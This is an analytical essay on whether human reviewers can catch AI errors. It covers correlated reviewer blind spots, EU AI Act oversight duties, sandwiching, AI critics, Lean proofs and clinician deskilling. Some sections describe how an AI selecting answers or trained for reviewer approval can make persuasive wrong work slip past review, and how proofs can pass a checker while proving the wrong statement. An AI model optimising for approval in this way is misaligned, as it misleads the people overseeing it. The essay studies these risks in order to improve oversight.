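With the blind spot, the second reviewer adds 5 points instead of 21, and the third adds almost nothing. A weaker reviewer with different training could add more. Someone who caught only 40% of errors, but whose misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's, would bring the total caught to 82%. But specialists from the wrong field may catch hardly any errors. On GPQA's science questions, they did only a little better than guessing.

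Reviewers with different training can still miss the same errors if they both read the AI's argument first, or if one sees the other's verdict. An AI reviewer can also miss them by copying another reviewer's conclusions, as GPT-4 did with the doctors' diagnoses. It helps if reviewers write down their conclusions before they talk to each other.

Adding a second reviewer also leads to more right answers being rejected. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, either can block an answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would block 19% of right answers. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, the pair would block about 17 right answers, while one reviewer would block 9. The pair would therefore block about eight more right answers while catching about two more wrong ones. Sending disagreements to a third expert would prevent some of these wrongful rejections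 but take up more of the experts' time.

### What EU law assumes

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 14, suppliers must provide each system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

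These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

The trials give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough. Training in evaluating an LLM's output did not fully protect the doctors in the first Pakistani trial. In the second, doctors did better with signals about particular cases than with such training alone. A supplier that only displayed a general warning might meet the wording of Article 14 without helping anyone find an error.

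Letting people override an AI helps only if they can tell when it is wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. An override was therefore about twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. This happened even though participants rejected a larger share of the wrong advice (39%) than of the right advice (28%), because the AI was usually right.

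The requirement for competent overseers has better support, since experience helped doctors dismiss false aneurysm marks and implausible cancer risks. But a deployer could easily choose overseers with the wrong kind of competence, such as seniority in a neighbouring field. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks avoid one source of shared mistakes, but the same resemblance could still mislead two officers with the same training.

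Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch wrong outputs. A deployer could measure this by adding known errors to routine work, as the researchers did in Pakistan, and removing them before they affected anyone. Fifty such errors would be enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. The deployer would also need to measure how often the same overseers rejected correct outputs, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.

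## Can expert review remain a check when the AI knows more than the expert?

Replacing an AI with one that makes fewer mistakes could leave people relying on more wrong work. This can happen if reviewers miss a much larger share of the mistakes that remain. Let e be the AI's error rate, m the share of its errors that reviewers miss, and a the share of its right work that they approve. Then

share of approved work that is wrong = em / (em + (1 − e)a)

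The table applies this to two hypothetical AIs that each produce 1,000 pieces of work. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct work from both, so a = 0.9.

| | Weaker AI (e = 0.20, m = 0.1) | Stronger AI (e = 0.05, m = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong and caught | 180 | 10 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 40 |
| Right but rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Right and approved | 720 | 855 |
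| Share of approved work that is wrong | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The stronger AI makes a quarter as many errors as the weaker one, but its approved work is less reliable. Review lowers the share of its work that is wrong only from 5% to 4.5%, and the reviewers rejected 95 correct pieces of work to catch 10 errors.

Stricter review doesn't necessarily make approved work more reliable. If e is the share of all work that is wrong, m is the share of wrong work that reviewers approve, and a is the share of correct work they approve, then the odds that approved work is wrong are e/(1 − e) × m/a. Reviewers affect these odds only through the ratio of m to a. If they reject half of the correct work and half of the wrong work, that ratio is 1, and the approved work is as unreliable as the work was before review.

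### Why reviewers might miss more errors

A rise in m does not by itself make approved work less reliable. If the weaker AI stopped making 170 of the 180 errors that reviewers would have caught, reviewers would miss 20 of its 30 remaining errors, and m would jump from 10% to 67%. But only 2.2% of approved work would be wrong, less than before. Approved work becomes less reliable only if the AI makes more errors of the kind that reviewers miss, as the stronger AI in the table does (40 instead of 20).

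Selecting work for approval could have this effect. Suppose an AI always gets a certain hard question wrong, and each of its wrong answers has a 10% chance of convincing the reviewer. If the software writes ten answers and submits the one most likely to win her approval, the chance that at least one would convince her is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The AI is no better or worse at answering the question, but m has risen from 10% to 65%. Training an AI on reviewers' approval can have a similar effect, and may have had one in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. AIs have changed people's political views more than elite debaters did, so a capable AI could probably make a strong case for a wrong answer.

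Reviewers could also miss more errors even without selection. People tend to give a better AI harder work, which reviewers understand less well. And a reviewer who has approved 50 correct answers in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against people alone and the AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

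When people were better than the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

The invented reviewers show how this can happen. Suppose each piece of work is a choice between two answers, and rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. Together, the reviewers and the AI are then right

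(1 − e)a + e(1 − m)

of the time. With the weaker AI, that comes to 90%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. With the stronger AI, it is 86.5%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. The reviewers reject right answers from both AIs at the same rate, but the stronger AI gives them few errors to correct in return.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They cite an experiment that tested several tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. If so, an expert's protection depends on how her skill compares with the AI's, and she could lose it as the AI improves, even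 if her own skill stays the same.

The type of participant, from doctors to students and crowd workers, made no significant difference in the pooled results, and neither did explanations or statements of the AI's confidence. These comparisons are between experiments with different tasks and AIs, so they could easily hide an advantage for experts on any particular task. Most of the experiments predate today's LLMs, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

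Later reviews of clinical studies mostly agree. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians who used an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone. LLMs improved clinicians' documentation, but about 26–36% of it still contained factual errors, depending on how the studies counted them.

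Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable count in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, with 121 of 140 studies reporting positive results. But the studies usually compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show whether the clinician added anything to the AI's performance.

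Some evidence points the other way. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and an LLM were more accurate than either's alone. Even medical students' diagnoses improved the results when pooled with those of one or more LLMs. Pooling differs from review because the person can't veto a right answer. It can help even when the person is less accurate than the AI, as long as the two make different mistakes.

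### Should doctors step aside?

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine doctors scored 15.9% on a subset of them. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that LLMs still fail unpredictably in adversarial tests. Two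 of its authors have a financial interest in the conclusion, because Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). That is a fair point about what patients want, but it doesn't address the claim about accuracy.

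A better objection is that average accuracy isn't the only reason for review. A doctor who lowers the average by a point might still be worth having if she prevents a few fatal errors, though she would have to be able to recognise them. The argument also assumes that someone has shown that the AI is better. In chess, which the essay uses as a comparison, the result of each game shows who played better, and by 2017 programs playing alone were beating the best teams of people and programs. Without such results, an AI that experts can't follow may know more than they do or may just be wrong.

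### Checking can be easier than producing

The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that a reviewer can check work she couldn't have done herself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes less than a minute. Someone who could never have found the factors can confirm them with certainty, however much cleverer the AI is and however persuasively it writes. If most work is this much easier to check than to do, m can stay low even when the AI is far ahead of its reviewers.

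The reply holds best where a question can be settled without relying on the reviewer's judgement. A computer can check a formal proof, and programmers can test a program. Forecasts can be compared with what happens, and a hundred forecasts that an AI rated 90% likely are enough for reviewers to see whether about 90 came true or only about 80. But reviewers can't tell from the AI's general reliability whether to believe its next forecast.

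Whether an AI's medical diagnoses can be checked depends on whether anyone follows up on the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI support at least did not cause many more cancers to be missed. The researchers could conclude this from the follow-up without knowing more than the AI about any particular mammogram.

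Without follow-up, errors can go unnoticed for a long time. The same review discusses an AI that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it gave a patient who had sepsis a higher score than one who didn't only 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Clinicians who used it every day had not noticed that its accuracy had drifted. They saw one patient at a time, and no single wrong score would have revealed the problem.

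The reply is most doubtful for strategy and policy. Suppose a government raises a tax on an AI's advice and the economy then grows by 2%. Nobody can observe how much it would have grown without the increase, so a reviewer has to judge the AI's argument, and checking an argument about what would happen may take as much knowledge as making one. Debate between AIs might help by narrowing the argument to a small claim that the reviewer can check, but it has been less dependable when judges lacked skill than when they only lacked access to a text.

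### Testing oversight while experts still know more

If experts can't judge an AI's work, they also can't judge whether a new method of review is working. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues propose studying the problem early, on tasks where some people still know more than the AI. They build on an idea from Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

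1. Non-experts, who understand what the task is but lack the knowledge to do it reliably, try to get good work out of the AI. They can question it however they like but can't ask an expert.
2. Experts, who have taken no part so far, grade the result.
3. The researchers change the method of oversight and repeat the process.

The non-experts stand in for future experts, who will face an AI that knows more than they do. Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people chat with an LLM, on two sets of hard questions. They report that it worked imperfectly but surprisingly well.

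*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI writes it. The users can't fully specify what they want or reliably verify what they get, so an expert who wasn't involved evaluates the software. The paper measures success by how close the users come to what expert supervision would have achieved.

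Sandwiching can show that a method fails, but success is harder to interpret. The non-experts in 2022 questioned an AI that was weaker than the available experts and had no particular reason to mislead them. An AI that surpassed all experts might make kinds of errors that no current model makes, and nobody would be able to grade the results.

### Critics that find faults and invent them

A reviewer can also have an AI look for errors. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code.

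People who used CriticGPT found substantially more of the faults than people who worked without it, but no more than CriticGPT found alone. They helped by judging which criticisms were real. CriticGPT alone reported nonexistent or trivial faults much more often than people did, and people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. The researchers could also adjust the system to produce longer lists with more false criticisms, or shorter lists with fewer.

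Reviewers also need skill to filter criticisms. If a reviewer can't tell real faults from invented ones, a critic will make her reject more correct work along with the wrong. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 pieces of the stronger AI's work, 50 of which are wrong, and a critic lowers the share of wrong pieces they approve from 80% to 40% but also lowers the share of correct pieces they approve from 90% to 60%. The share of approved work that is wrong then falls from 4.5% to 3.4%, but the reviewers reject 380 correct pieces instead of 95.

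AI critics have become much more capable since CriticGPT, as the AI-assisted review of the FrontierMath problems showed. But the study by Elasky and colleagues included the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 among its critics, and criticism still seemed to help only the judges that tested the criticism.

### What a proof assistant leaves to the reader

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need to judge the argument, because a small program checks every step. Even if the proof is thousands of pages long and no one can understand it, the formal statement it proves is true as long as the proof passes and the program has no bugs.

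However, that statement may not express the intended claim. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof that x − y = 0 only when x and y are equal, but forgets that Lean treats x and y as natural numbers. An AI could disprove the formal statement with x = 3 and y = 5, and Lean would accept the disproof, even though the intended claim is obviously true. An error can also make a statement too easy to prove, for example if the statement assumes two conditions that nothing can satisfy together.

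Such mistakes may be more common among the statements an AI proves than among all the statements it is given. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally easy, and that an AI proves all 20 but only 7% of the other 980. About 22% of its 89 or so proofs will then answer a question nobody meant to ask, even though only 2% of the statements were faulty. Selecting proofs that pass the check favours errors the check can't detect, just as selecting answers that human reviewers approve favours errors the reviewers can't detect.

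Proof assistants still make review much easier. The reader only has to understand the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. For example, outside mathematicians could judge that OpenAI's Lean code probably stated the Navier–Stokes problem correctly. But definitions can be long, particularly in areas that nobody has formalised before. A business strategy or a diagnosis generally has no formal statement to check.

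### Does relying on AI erode reviewers' skill?

Reviewers could also miss a larger share of errors because they get worse at reviewing. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study in detail. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others. The study covers 19 doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

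In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was no sign of a fall in how often they found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, but they found too few for a clear comparison.

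The study didn't randomise when the AI was introduced, so other changes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more rushed or more tired. He also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking.

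Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in their reply *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the word "deskilling". They call the change skill reallocation, because doctors may practise spotting growths less and concentrate on other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two colleagues respond that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

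A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
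|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with over 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed clearly from those before it. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits.

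A temporary loss would still matter for review, because a reviewer works with the AI every day. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may look less carefully for the growths it misses. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the AI was on. But colonoscopy is a visual task, and it's unclear whether people who rely on an LLM's reasoning also become worse at finding its flaws.

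van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI turned off. On real patients, that practice could have a cost. In a pooled analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, so turning it off could mean missing adenomas in about 8 patients out of every 100. Simulated examinations would avoid this, if they keep the same skills in practice.
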